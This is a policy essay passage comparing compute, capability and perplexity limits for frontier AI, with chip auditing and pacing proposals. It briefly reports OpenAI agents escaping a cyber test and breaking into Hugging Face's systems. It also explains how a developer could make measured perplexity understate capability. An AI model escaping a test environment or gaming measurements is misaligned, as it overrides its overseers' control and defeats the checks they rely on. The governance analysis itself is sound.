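The argument for limiting capability is that capability causes the harm. Such a limit would exempt a large but harmless model and cover a small, dangerous one made by distillation. It would not become outdated just because engineers learned to train models more efficiently.

Companies already use thresholds like this. In Anthropic's framework, a model reaches the higher of two cyber tiers if it can conduct operations "completely and autonomously", develop new methods of attack and adapt to stay in a network. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but says it is getting closer to the higher one. OpenAI concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest cyber level in its own framework. The two companies define their levels differently, and Anthropic ran most of its tests itself, so these decisions do not form a common standard.

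OpenAI's handling of Astra in August suggests a way to deal with uncertain tests. OpenAI says it could not yet rule out that the model had reached the top level, so it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. This put the burden on showing that the model was below the threshold. That is safer than waiting for a successful attack, but a company can almost never prove that a model lacks an ability. A regulator who demanded proof would probably restrict every advanced model, so the rule would have to say how much testing is enough.

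Tests also become less useful as models improve. Successive OpenAI models scored 0.4, 7.8 and 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard harness. When Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on its ability to run online influence campaigns, the model scored within the range for the company's higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because models now score so well on the test that it no longer distinguishes between them. A treaty that named a particular benchmark might need amending within a year.

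Belfield accepts that a capability rule would be more direct, but he objects that developers often discover an ability only after training or even release, when thieves may already have stolen the model or users may have caused harm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that a test for known dangers misses unknown ones. Both works therefore favour compute as a stand-in that officials can measure before training begins.

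Compute is also comparatively visible because a large training run needs thousands of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and months of work. Belfield thought in 2024 that governments would have to watch only five to ten companies. He noted that one to three firms control many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. In one proposal he describes, an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is calculating.

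A rule on compute has to distinguish the total number of operations from the number performed per second. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals to cap a training run at 10²⁵ operations and a group of chips at 10²⁰ operations per second. A group running at that speed would reach the training cap in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A speed limit therefore slows a forbidden run but doesn't prevent it, so inspectors still need records of how long the chips ran and what they were used for.

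The main weakness of a fixed limit on total training compute is that the same amount of compute yields more capability every year. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year, then after three years a developer can achieve with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations what once took 10²⁵. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, but it still needs a basis for choosing the new number.

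Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using capability tests to adjust the compute threshold. If a new model matched an older one across a broad set of tests with a quarter of the compute, the regulator could divide the threshold by four. They also suggest keeping a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But each reduction brings more developers under the rule, until it loses the advantage of applying to only a few very large companies.

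A combined system could use all three kinds of rule, because each becomes useful at a different time:

| What the rule measures | When officials can apply it | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before and during training | Chip records and energy use | Misses better methods and gains made after training |
| Capability of the unfiltered model | After training, before wider internal use | Elicitation by outside testers | Gives a minimum, not a maximum |
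| Released version | Before release and after updates | Tests of the product with its filters on | Does not cover theft or internal use |

Belfield's plan for domestic regulation follows a similar order. Companies would notify the government before a large training run and assess its risks, auditors would check data centres, and regulators could hold back a model until independent tests showed it was acceptably safe. Checks at release come too late for some dangers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's cyber tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

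One round of testing would not be enough either, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled without any change to the model. A regulator could approve a model for use with specified tools, budgets and settings, and require new tests when the developer changes them. This would be sensible for a hosted service, where the operator controls the settings, but it would do little for downloadable models because users can choose their own settings.

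### What an agreement could limit

Most plans for international AI agreements borrow from nuclear controls. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and argued that an analogy can help even when the technologies differ, for instance by showing why a policy that worked for one technology would fail for another. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national rules and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use exports. The MTCR is an analogy for limits on AI models rather than an established precedent, and it is useful mainly for separating what a system can do from what its maker declares.

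The agreements that companies and governments have reached so far set no ceiling on AI models. Signatories to the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. A joint text announced in Paris on 9 November supports independent assessments and better incident reporting. The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

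Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further that month and proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until researchers can better understand and monitor their models (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements" but gave no initial figure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

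perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave the token that actually came next. If p is always one-eighth, the perplexity is 8. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so a limit would forbid models from going below some value.

Perplexity is closer to a physical measurement than a hacking test is. A developer can track it during training and stop before crossing the limit, and the result does not depend on finding the right tools. But it varies with the text chosen for the test and with how the model divides text into tokens. Reinforcement learning could also make a model better at attacking networks without making it better at predicting text in general.

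A developer can also make a model's perplexity understate its capability. Suppose a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one-half, which gives it a perplexity of 2. If the developer adds a step that moves half of that probability to other tokens, the measured perplexity doubles to 4. Removing the step restores the original model, much as filling a missile's tanks restores its range. Inspectors could not rely on the developer's reported score and would need access to the weights and the software that runs them.

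Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed Pachocki's plan. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a limit would need a scale that extends beyond human performance. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. This shows it was more efficient at those games, but doesn't measure how much more intelligent it is in general.

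Other proposals would limit the pace of development. Also on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He acknowledged that smaller research projects would continue and make up part of the lost time. A delay is easy to define, but it does not limit how capable the finished model will be.

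*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes instead to limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Companies would log every job and the chip-hours it used, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version could not withstand companies determined to cheat, but stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

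Their plan doesn't require finding a model's maximum capability, because it measures work already done on the chips. But auditors must judge the purpose of that work. Training a model to find security flaws so that engineers can repair them may also teach it to exploit them, and a company that wanted to do more capabilities research would have good reason to record such training as safety work.
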